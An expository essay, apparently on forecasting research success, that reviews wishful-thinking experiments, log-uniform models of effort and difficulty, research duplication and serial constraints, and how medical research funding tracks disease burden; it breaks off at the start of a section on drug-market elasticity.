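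In 1951, Marks tested whether children were more likely to expect an outcome if they wanted it. The children drew from packs of cards after hearing what share of each pack had pictures. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of them expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was much smaller in adults. In a 1953 version with undergraduates, 61 per cent expected to draw the marked card when it would win them points and 48 per cent when it would lose them points.

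*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) is a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind. It covers 17 reports and includes only studies that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no real control over it. The results depended on what the experimenters asked.

| What participants gave | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome | 95 per cent interval |
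|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction, in games of chance | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| A likelihood, in games of chance | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| A likelihood, in real-world settings | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is about what we would see if 60 per cent of people predicted an outcome when they wanted it and 40 per cent when they did not. The other measure, *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. So when people had to name the card that would come up, they often named the one they wanted. But when they had to say how likely a card was to come up, their wishes made no difference on average.

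The null result comes partly from a 1995 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu, who called wishful thinking "elusive". In four experiments, people looked at a grid of coloured squares or a jar of beads and judged the chance that a random draw would produce a certain colour. Some would win money if it did, and the most accurate judge also won a prize. The money had no significant effect in two of the experiments. In the other two, according to Krizan and Windschitl, people thought the profitable colour slightly less likely (*g* = −0.45 and −0.63).

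One explanation for the split is that people guess the outcome they want when they have to name one and have no good reason to choose either. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support this "biased guessing" account. This account also fits the card games, where the effect tended to be largest when the odds were even. People who guess this way have not misjudged the odds, so if some people who say "we will solve it" are doing the same, asking them for a percentage may produce a more sober answer.

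### Football fans and wheat prices

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that the prizes in laboratory studies were too small to motivate people. They asked fans of American football to predict every week's games during the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. Of the 728 fans who began, 386 completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Their favourite teams won exactly half their games, but the fans predicted a win about 69 per cent of the time. After adjusting for the bookmakers' odds, the quality of the teams and how well the fans knew them, Massey and colleagues found that fans were 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite team than for other teams.

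Over four months of results, the fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they were as optimistic at the end of the season as after the first month. Their bias was largest in evenly matched games, where they predicted a win for their team about 70 per cent of the time.

That does not mean they thought the team had a 70 per cent chance. A fan who puts the chance at 51 per cent will predict a win every time, so a slight bias in belief can produce a large bias in predictions. The fans' forecasts of the margin of victory were also biased, which makes pure guessing a less likely explanation. Loyalty is harder to rule out, since some fans may have been unwilling to predict a defeat they expected. Massey and colleagues reply that the bias extended to teams people merely liked, and grew in weeks when fans wanted a win more. The fans had also chosen their teams, so this was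 not a true experiment.

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports an experiment on whether people's forecasts shift towards the outcome they want. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts adapted from stock market prices, told them that the charts showed wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price at a later date. He randomly made some students "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the others "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups saw the same charts and received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers on average, with a standard error of £123. That gap was just under 4 per cent of the possible price range, which ran from £4,000 to £16,000. Mayraz had left out 13 students who admitted slanting their answers, and including them reduced the gap to £390.

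The result may not be reliable. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez repeated the experiment in 2022 and found the opposite, apparent pessimism.

### When the outcome is frightening

Engelmann and colleagues noticed that most laboratory studies of wishful thinking had offered people something to gain, whereas everyday examples usually involve something to fear, such as a disease, so they used a threat instead. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew that one tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they earned more by being accurate. They were right 72.3 per cent of the time when the patch had the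 harmless tilt and 68.6 per cent when it had the threatening one.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money. The gap was 17 percentage points among 221 people who did a similar task, 4 points among 426 people who had to combine eight patches, and 8 points among 407 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was mostly red or mostly blue. Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence, and the ratings showed a bias of about the same size, so the bias seems to have affected what people believed as well as which button they pressed.

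A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses and gains. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time. Total earnings were the same on average. The group facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the group facing gains leaned about 5 points toward pessimism. This may explain why earlier experiments with prizes had found so little wishful thinking.

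On average, these participants saw fewer threats than there were, though a minority erred the other way. Some people deliberately expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. Participants with this habit tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was clear only after Engelmann and colleagues excluded those who had found the instructions difficult. The pessimism about gains may have been a form of insurance, because someone who bets that no gain is coming collects the accuracy bonus if they are right and the gain if they are wrong. Consistent with this, the pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who said they liked taking risks.

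Another theory, proposed by Vosgerau (2010) in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, is that having something at stake arouses people, and they mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely, whether it is good or bad. High stakes would then make both disaster and rescue seem more probable. But de Molière and Harris (2016) failed to replicate the effect, and their combined analysis of the data favoured no effect.

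The fear experiments fit a problem like AI alignment better than the card games do, because people want a solution mostly to avoid a disaster. But believing that the danger was never real is just as comforting as believing that someone will find a solution, and it requires no optimism about research.

### Do higher stakes or better pay change the bias?

There are two main theories of where the bias comes from. In the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's model (2005), people in effect choose how far to deceive themselves, by weighing the pleasure of a rosy belief against the cost of acting on it. Mayraz has a simpler model in which desire distorts beliefs automatically. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that someone would give to an outcome *s* with nothing at stake, the probability they actually give is

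*q*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × exp(*ψf*(*s*)),

where *f*(*s*) is what they gain if *s* happens and *ψ* measures how optimistic they are, with negative values for pessimists. Suppose the person's undistorted belief about the wheat price is a bell curve with variance *σ*², and each extra pound on the price is worth *κ* to them. The distorted belief is then the same bell curve, shifted by *ψκσ*². In the self-deception model the shift is proportional to *κσ*²/*α*, where *α* is the size of the accuracy bonus.

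In both formulas, the bias grows with the stakes and with uncertainty, but the formulas differ on how bonuses for accuracy affect it. If people choose their self-deception, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. Mayraz found no such reduction. The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with a maximum bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues raised the accuracy bonus as much as 200-fold and also saw no reduction in the bias in their first three experiments.

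In the fourth experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them, the larger bonus did reduce the bias among those who said they sometimes counted. The 36 people who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time, and their remaining bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Money seems to work by getting people to collect better evidence, not by making them more honest with themselves. A prize for accurate forecasts of a research breakthrough may therefore do little if forecasters have no way to collect better evidence.

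The evidence that uncertainty increases the bias is more consistent. In the wheat experiment, the bias was £635 on the charts that students found harder to predict and £269 on the others. People who looked at striped patches were also more biased when the tilt was hard to see, and the football fans were most biased about close games.

We don't yet know whether larger stakes make the bias worse. When Mayraz halved what participants stood to gain, the bias fell by about half, but that comparison used only 24 people's answers and the difference could have been due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues compared losses of 10p and £5. Participants felt more anxious about the larger loss, but their bias rose by only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Having something to lose may matter more than how much there is to lose, so we cannot assume that bias grows in proportion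 to the harm a problem threatens.

Some researchers now question whether the bias is irrational. In 2024 the psychologists David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued that people shift their beliefs toward what they want when news makes them feel better or worse than they had expected, and that they treat this surprise in their feelings as evidence. Someone who did this could follow the ordinary rules for updating beliefs and still end up believing what they wished. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) reanalysed the first three of their five experiments and found that the results held up when participants who had failed attention checks were included. They could not find the data for the fourth and could reproduce only part of the fifth. Even if the theory is right, relief is poor evidence about whether a technical problem has a solution.

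### From the laboratory to forecasts about research

None of these experiments asked anyone when researchers would solve a problem. In some ways such forecasts look more vulnerable to desirability bias. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know they will soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts a breakthrough in twenty years may never have to answer for it, whereas a card player learns the result within seconds. The uncertainty is also much greater than for a football game. And if fans who got clear feedback every week stayed optimistic for a whole season, a person who gets feedback once or twice in a career seems unlikely to learn to correct the bias.

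Expertise may not protect much against wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study in which professional investment managers tended to expect the outcomes they preferred. As with the voters of 1932, though, this does not show whether their preferences shaped their expectations or the other way around.

Researchers also differ from card players because they can affect the outcome, which makes some of their optimism reasonable. A runner who wants to win a race will train harder and is right to expect a better result. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review for this reason. A scientist who wants a cure may likewise raise the odds by working on it, so we cannot call their higher forecast biased without knowing how much the work helps. An investor, a minister or a newspaper reader who wants the cure but does nothing to bring it about is more like the football fan.

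The effects were also small. The Farmers' and Bakers' predictions differed by less than 4 per cent of the price range, and people threatened with a shock were 4 points less accurate. If a bias of that size carried over to research, it would raise a 40 per cent forecast to about 45 per cent, which is not enough to take anyone from serious doubt to "it will be solved". People who go that far probably have other reasons too, such as one of the philosophical arguments, a general faith in progress or a job that requires them to sound confident.

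A motive for believing something doesn't make it false. Almost everybody wants researchers to solve alignment, including people with good evidence that they will and people who expect them to fail. Mayraz's design suggests a better test than asking what forecasters want. We can give the same technical evidence to people who would gain from opposite answers, or remove the problem's name and all mention of its stakes before asking for a forecast. If forecasters give a lower chance of success when they don't know the stakes, then the need for a solution was raising their estimates.

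## A model of importance, effort and the chance of success by a deadline

Even a forecaster with no preference about the outcome has a reason to consider a problem's importance, because important problems can attract effort, and effort makes a solution more likely. How much importance should change the forecast depends on how much extra effort it attracts and how much that effort raises the chance of success. That increase is hard to estimate because it depends on the problem's difficulty, which people usually learn only by solving it.

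### When nobody knows the order of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a deliberately crude model for planning work on problems whose cost is hard to estimate in advance. Nobody can estimate the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor as well as a charity could estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop. In the model, each problem has a difficulty, *D*, measured in units of effort. Researchers have no solution until their total effort reaches *D*, when they have a complete one.

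Someone who doesn't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten should spread their belief widely. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than 30 per cent of the probability. On a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, such a belief forms a broad, smooth hump, and he approximates the hump with a flat-topped box. This is a log-uniform belief: it gives the same probability to every tenfold range between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest plausible difficulty *y*. The chance that effort *z* is enough is then the share of the box that *z* covers:

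P(success by effort *z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 100 million researcher-years (10² to 10⁸), with equal probability for each of the six tenfold ranges in between. Effort of 10,000 researcher-years covers two of these ranges, so the chance of success is 33 per cent. If the problem's importance attracts ten times as much effort, 100,000 researcher-years, the chance is 50 per cent. Each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises the chance as much as going from 10 million to 20 million.

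The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have risen from 1:2 to 1:1, an odds ratio of 2. A forecaster who thought the problem equally likely to be important or unimportant would start with a 42 per cent chance of success and move to 50 per cent on learning that it was important. That is a real change, but too small to persuade someone who doubted that the problem would be solved in time.

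The tenfold figure is invented, but there is reason to expect effort to rise with the stakes. Cotton-Barratt considers a single funder and a problem whose solution would bring a steady benefit every year. The funder should keep spending until the next dollar would do more good earning interest, which happens when total spending reaches *kB*/*i*. *B* is the yearly benefit, *i* is the interest rate and *k* measures how much a proportional increase in effort raises the chance of success. If interest is 3 per cent and the funder expects at least an even chance of success by the time effort reaches a thousand times its current total, total spending should be about twice the yearly benefit.

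A funder who follows this rule spends ten times as much on a problem that matters ten times as much. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of importance, so in the example a problem must be a thousand times as important to have a chance of success 50 percentage points higher. Real funders may adjust their spending to importance much less than this, and the best measurements of how much they adjust it come from medicine.

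### Why the width of the range matters

A tenfold rise in effort can change the chance of success slightly or completely, depending on how much people already know about the problem's difficulty.

| Plausible difficulty, in researcher-years | Chance with 10,000 | Chance with 100,000 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10¹² | 33% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 10² to 10⁸ | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 33% | 67% | 4 |
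| 10⁴ to 10⁵ | 0% | 100% | no finite value |

The bottom row covers jobs such as building a bridge or sequencing one more genome. Engineers know roughly what these jobs will take, and the only uncertainty is whether someone will pay for them. If a job gets funded because it is important, it gets done. People who expect a problem to be solved because it is important may be thinking of jobs like these.

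Many problems combine a search of unknown length with a predictable part. Suppose that researchers in the running example (10² to 10⁸) also know a slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years. Then raising effort from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success from 33 to 100 per cent. Or suppose instead that whoever finds the answer must still spend 50,000 researcher-years on routine testing and production. Then the chance is zero with 10,000 researcher-years and 45 per cent with 100,000, because only half of the 100,000 is left for the search. In early 2020 nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against COVID-19, but doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because manufacturing and delivering doses for billions of people required far more money.

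A single best guess at the difficulty leaves out the uncertainty. In the running example, the median difficulty is 100,000 researcher-years, and a planner who treats that as the true figure will think a tenfold rise in effort raises the chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent. The average is about 7.2 million, because a few very large possible values pull it up, and a planner who uses it will think the chance is zero with either budget. The first planner overestimates the benefit of extra effort, and the second underestimates it.

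These figures also assume that a solution exists. If there is a 20 per cent chance that there is no solution, 33 and 50 per cent become 27 and 40, and no amount of effort can raise the chance of success above 80 per cent.

### Do problems differ much in how they respond to effort?

The choice of *x* and *y* is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Raising the highest plausible difficulty from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ lowers the chances in the example from 33 and 50 per cent to 25 and 38 per cent. A hundredfold error lowers each chance by only about a quarter because the formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty.

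Some people have gone further and argued that most problems respond to effort in much the same way. If doubling the effort on one problem gives a 10 per cent chance of success, a problem ten times less responsive would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. It is hard to think of many solvable problems that respond so little. A problem ten times more responsive would be solved by a single doubling, and people have usually solved those already.

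Cotton-Barratt's version of the argument shows where it can fail. He splits responsiveness into three factors: the chance that the problem is solvable at all with the effort people might ever devote to it, the logarithm of how far there may be to go, and whether success is plausible yet. Only the logarithm is sure to stay within a modest range. The first factor is close to zero for a perpetual motion machine, which will almost certainly never work. The third is close to zero for sending people to other stars, which may be possible one day but would not happen next year even with twice the budget.

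A pessimist about a particular problem usually claims that it is one of these exceptions. Hamming made such a claim when he said that nobody had "an attack" on antigravity. The log-uniform model cannot refute it, because the model assumes no knowledge of the problem's difficulty, and the pessimist claims to have some. If the pessimist is right, the next doubling of effort raises the chance of success by much less than 5 percentage points.

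Evidence from whole fields of research gives the model some support. Nicholas Rescher observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt derived the same law from his theoretical model before he came across Rescher's work. He also describes a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of leading contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in young ones the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total, so ten times as many contributors meant about three times as many leading ones. The number of leading contributors is a loose measure of progress, and a field contains many problems rather than one, but the result suggests that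 extra effort achieves more while a field is new.

### Ten times the people, less than ten times the work

In the model so far, a tenfold rise in effort produces ten times as much useful research. But if two teams run the same experiments, they use twice the effort to get one set of results.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can happen by accident, as when two researchers who have never heard of each other discover the same improvement to an inkjet printer, or deliberately, as when companies race for a patent that only one can have. An important problem is likely to suffer more from both, because it attracts more people and offers a bigger reward.

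Economists measure the effect with a parameter, *λ*, in a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the model relates technology, *A*, to research input, *I*, by

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*,

where *θ* is a constant and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If *λ* is 1, ten times the researchers make progress ten times as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, they make progress only 3.2 times as fast. In the running example, importance would then multiply effective effort by 3.2 instead of ten and raise the chance of success from 33 to 42 per cent.

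The true figure may be even lower. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, ten times as many researchers do only 1.6 times as much useful work, and the chance of success rises only to 37 per cent. The paper also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research input by labour. Erdil and colleagues give a reason to suspect that poor data push some estimates down. If a study counts the wrong researchers, or counts patents across a change in patent law, its measure of input will rise and fall for reasons unrelated to progress, and *λ* will look small even where extra research helps a lot. Often no available measure of input fits the data noticeably better than assuming that input has no effect. So 0.2 is a poor guide to any single problem, but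 it is a good reason not to assume that *λ* is 1.

AI agents duplicate work too. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents shared notes while rewriting a software library. Two of them started from the same version, independently chose the same next feature and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, earning the same score. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, but it happened again. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel cost $280, compared with $92 for one working alone. The three reached higher accuracy sooner, which matters when there is a deadline, but they sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing one another's results.

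People who avoid duplicating work have to spend time coordinating it. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous simplification. It applies best to projects that are already close to their deadline, since people who join early have time to make up for the time spent training them. Adding people is therefore less likely to help when a problem's importance becomes obvious only near the deadline.

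### Work that has to happen in order

Some research cannot go faster however many people join, because each step depends on the result of the one before. This is serial work. Suppose that a solution requires ten years of such steps and another 10,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely after that. With *n* researchers, the time needed in years is

10 + 10,000/*n*.

A thousand researchers would take 20 years, ten thousand would take 11, and a hundred thousand would take just over ten. Going from a thousand researchers to ten thousand would therefore be enough to meet a deadline 15 years away, but no number of researchers could meet a deadline nine years away.

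Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers, however many there were, could not do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Economists' standard models of growth leave this out, since they allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell argues that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort people can use productively. Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, raise the ceiling, but inventing those tools is also research and takes time.

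Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

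It is unclear how often serial work causes people to miss a deadline. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of having them work in parallel. The philosopher Toby Ord lists serial work among the reasons to start early on dangers to humanity's survival, but he is least sure of this reason because the examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that size could be decisive for a programme with three years to run, but it hardly matters to one with forty.

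We can add serial work to the model by including the chance that the necessary sequential steps will fit before the deadline. If that chance is 60 per cent, regardless of the total effort the problem needs, then chances of success of 33 and 50 per cent fall to 20 and 30 per cent. Even unlimited money cannot raise the chance of success above 60 per cent. In practice, problems that need more total work probably also need more sequential steps. Each further tenfold rise in effort would then add less to the chance of success than the one before, because the additional problems it could solve would be the least likely to fit before the deadline.

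These obstacles compound. If the running example has a *λ* of 0.5, a 20 per cent chance that no solution exists and a 60 per cent chance that the serial steps can be finished by the deadline, ten times as many researchers would raise the chance of success from 16 to 20 per cent.

### What a later deadline is worth

In many fields effort grows each year, so the date of the deadline affects how much work gets done before it. If total effort grows at a constant rate, Cotton-Barratt's model gives a constant chance of success each year until effort reaches the top of the range. Mathematicians' records of how long conjectures stay open are one way to check this. At 7 per cent growth, total effort doubles about every ten years, so in the running example postponing the deadline by a decade adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Postponing it by about 34 years would have the same effect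 as a tenfold rise in effort.

When serial work is the obstacle, more time helps more than more money. A team that has the people it needs but is two years short of finishing its experiments would finish if the deadline were two years later, but a larger budget would not help.

The deadline may also be unknown. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that extra work then matters most in the scenarios where time is short, because less other work will have been done in them. Suppose the world will put 1,000 researcher-years into the running example if the deadline comes early and 100,000 if it comes late. Another 100 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points in the early scenario and by less than 0.01 in the late one. The extra work makes more difference in the early scenario even though the problem is much less likely to be solved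 there, at 17 per cent against 50.

Five of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated how much more work AI safety would receive if human-level AI arrived in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20. Their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of ten. In the running example, the extra time would add 2 points by the lowest estimate and 25 by the highest. Cotton-Barratt warns that his conclusions depend heavily on assuming logarithmic returns.

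### Important problems that are still unsolved

Forecasters usually ask about problems that people have already tried and failed to solve, and often more people have failed at the important ones than at the unimportant ones. This is a selection effect. Somebody has already solved the important problems that turned out to be easy, so forecasters no longer ask about them.

Two hypothetical problems, one important and one unimportant, each started with a plausible difficulty of 100 to 100 million researcher-years. Researchers have since spent 100,000 researcher-years on the important one and 1,000 on the unimportant one without solving either. Each failure rules out difficulties below the effort already spent, and the remaining probability is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the rest of the range. The median difficulty is now about 3.2 million researcher-years (10^6.5) for the important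 problem and about 320,000 (10^5.5) for the unimportant one.

Now give each problem another 10,000 researcher-years. The total for the important problem rises by only a tenth, and its chance of yielding is

log(1.1) / log(1,000) = 1.4 per cent.

The total effort on the unimportant problem rises elevenfold, so its chance of being solved by the deadline is log(11) / log(100,000), or 21 per cent. To have the same chance, the important problem would need about 320,000 more researcher-years, 32 times as many as the unimportant one.

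The gap between the two problems does not depend much on assuming a box distribution. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which someone with no idea of a problem's scale would arrive at after seeing a certain amount of effort fail. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is *α*/*z*, where *z* is the effort so far and *α* depends on how hard such problems tend to be. If *α* is 0.1, another 10,000 researcher-years gives the important problem a 0.9 per cent chance of being solved and the unimportant one a 21 per cent chance.

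Failure also raises the chance that a problem has no solution. If that chance was 20 per cent for each problem at the start, it is now 33 per cent for the important problem and 23 per cent for the other.

All these numbers depend on four assumptions: that the two problems looked equally hard at the start, that earlier researchers would have recognised a solution, that a researcher-year in the past was as useful as one in the future, and that researchers learned nothing from the failures except that the problem was still open. Researchers usually learn more than that. They may have proved half of what they need, or shown that the obvious methods cannot work. If a new instrument or a new kind of computer has changed what people can try, a century of earlier failure may be nearly irrelevant.

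The important problem's stakes attracted effort, and the failure of that effort is the evidence that the problem is hard; the stakes themselves did not make it harder. A forecaster who already knows how much work has failed should use that figure, without lowering the estimate again because the problem is important. Among problems with the same amount of failed work, importance is again a good sign. If two problems have each had 100,000 researcher-years of failed work, and the stakes bring one of them another 100,000 while the other gets 10,000, their chances of being solved by the deadline are 10 per cent and 1.4 per cent. The odds ratio is about 8, much larger than in the original example, though the important problem will still probably stay unsolved.

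### Is the problem hard, or is the approach wrong?

In Cotton-Barratt's model, every researcher-year brings people closer to the solution, but in practice researchers may spend decades on an approach that could never have worked. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models this possibility with a solver who can work on existing approaches or spend resources to think of a new one. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, which is sooner on average if the problem is easy. So when an approach has failed for a while, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

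A solver who knew how hard the problem was would do best to give each new approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. Wu proves that a solver who does not know should return to abandoned approaches. In one of his examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes one unit of time on average if the problem is hard and half a unit if it is easy. The solver works on one approach for 1.06 units and then tries another.

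By then, the chance that the original approach is valid is 41 per cent under Wu's formula. After the solver has spent just as long on the new approach without success, that chance rises to 43 per cent, even though the solver has done no more work on the original. This is because the solver's estimate of the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 60 to 69 per cent, which makes the early failure weaker evidence against the original approach. The solver works on both approaches for a short time before trying a third.

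Failed effort is evidence of a problem's difficulty only if some of it went into approaches that could have worked. When people keep trying the same few approaches without success, the most likely explanation is eventually that all of them are flawed. Work on a flawed approach provides no evidence about how hard the problem is, so the solver's estimate of its difficulty gradually returns to where it began. If the important problem's 100,000 researcher-years all went into two or three fashionable methods, a 1.4 per cent chance may be too low for a team with a new method.

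Spending more on existing approaches cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that at least one of them is valid. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field is working on five approaches, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being valid. The limit is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty approaches it would be 88 per cent. Importance therefore helps more when it attracts people with new ideas than when it enlarges the existing teams.

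Funding may not encourage that variety. Wu considers an entrepreneur who does the work of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward for success, with an investor taking the rest. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few.

A deadline can hasten or delay a solver's move to new approaches. When difficulty is known, mild time pressure makes a very patient solver move on sooner. Under heavy pressure, the solver puts off the effort of thinking of something new and keeps working on the approaches already at hand. Wu notes that psychologists have found a similar pattern, with creativity highest under intermediate time pressure.

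If even the hard version of the problem is solvable, Wu's solver should never stop looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. If the hard version is impossible, the solver should eventually give up. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that approaches look equally promising before anyone tries them, though real researchers can often tell good ideas from bad ones. But it explains how a field can be right to continue after long failure, even with little reason to expect success by a given date.

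### When importance shifts the odds a lot

Importance can greatly change a forecast when several conditions hold together. If just one fails, for example because there is too little time for the serial steps, that can cancel the benefit of all the others.

- The stakes bring many times more effort than a similar problem with lower stakes would get. Twice as much adds only 5 points in the running example, even with no crowding.
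- People have a fairly good idea of the difficulty, and it lies beyond ordinary effort but within reach of the larger effort. A slow method that is sure to work is the clearest case.
- A solution probably exists, and researchers have some plausible way to begin.
- Many people can work at once without repeating one another, and the steps that must follow in order will fit before the deadline.
- The new money and people go into approaches that nobody has properly tried.
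- The coming effort is large compared with the effort that has already failed, or new tools have made the old failures a poor guide.

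## How much effort importance attracts and what it buys in medicine

Medicine is the best field for measuring how much effort a problem's importance attracts and what that effort produces, because statisticians estimate the harm each disease does, public funders publish what they spend on it, and regulators record every drug they approve.

### Does research money follow the harm a disease does?

Researchers usually measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to disability or early death. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the burden of 29 conditions with what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, spent on each. The number of people with a disease did not predict its funding, and the number of deaths predicted it only weakly.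 DALYs predicted it best, but accounted for just 39 per cent of the variation. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding, while peptic ulcers and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease received little.

Congress had asked an expert panel to review how the NIH set its priorities, and the panel recommended giving burden more weight. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison with the 2006 budget and found that funding matched burden no better than before. DALYs now accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in funding. A disease with twice the burden received 37 per cent more money on average, so one with ten times the burden would receive about 2.8 times as much. Many diseases received far more or far less than this average relationship would predict. The NIH spent about $5,000 for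 every healthy year that North Americans lost to AIDS, and $41 for every year they lost to COPD.

In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) extended the record to 2019 and found an even weaker link between funding and disease burden. Excluding AIDS, DALYs accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in funding in an average year, and deaths for about 6 per cent. Part of the drop from 33 per cent probably comes from the method. Gillum and colleagues compared logarithms, which measure proportional differences, while Carter and Gevorkian compared raw shares, which give a few heavily funded diseases more influence on the result.

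In 2016 the US government increased spending on Alzheimer's research by about 5 per cent of the NIH budget, although Alzheimer's share of the disease burden had not changed. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. Funding for a problem can therefore rise more than the work on it does.

Newer studies have found similar mismatches within single branches of medicine. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between the burden of skin diseases and their NIH funding, so burden accounted for about a tenth of the variation in funding. In China, the number of cancer drug trials grew rapidly between 2014 and 2023, but the trials did not become better matched to the burden of each cancer, as the title of Huang, Li and colleagues' *Growing disparities* (2026)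 indicates.

The largest study, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole world. It used a language model to sort 8.6 million research papers into 16 groups of diseases. Between 1999 and 2019, the mismatch between each group's share of research and its share of the disease burden fell by half because infectious diseases were doing less harm. Scientists had hardly changed what they studied. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the mismatch with every group's share of research fixed at its 1999 level, it fell by almost the same amount. The shares of research showed no sign of following the burden even after ten years.

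The correlation between funding and burden could be weak even if funders respond to need. Successful research reduces the burden of a disease, so a well-funded disease can later look overfunded. For example, effective drugs were already keeping many Americans with AIDS alive by 2004, when Gillum and colleagues measured the burden. Funders may also avoid a terrible disease because nobody has a promising idea for treating it. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (2026) disputes the assumption, common in this literature, that funding ought to be proportional to burden. Whatever the reason for the weak correlation, a forecaster who knows only that a disease does great harm cannot infer that it gets a great deal of research.

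### Why effort follows the ability to pay

A company develops a drug if it expects to sell enough of it, so its decision depends on how much patients, insurers and governments will pay. Economists describe how strongly effort responds to the size of this market with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

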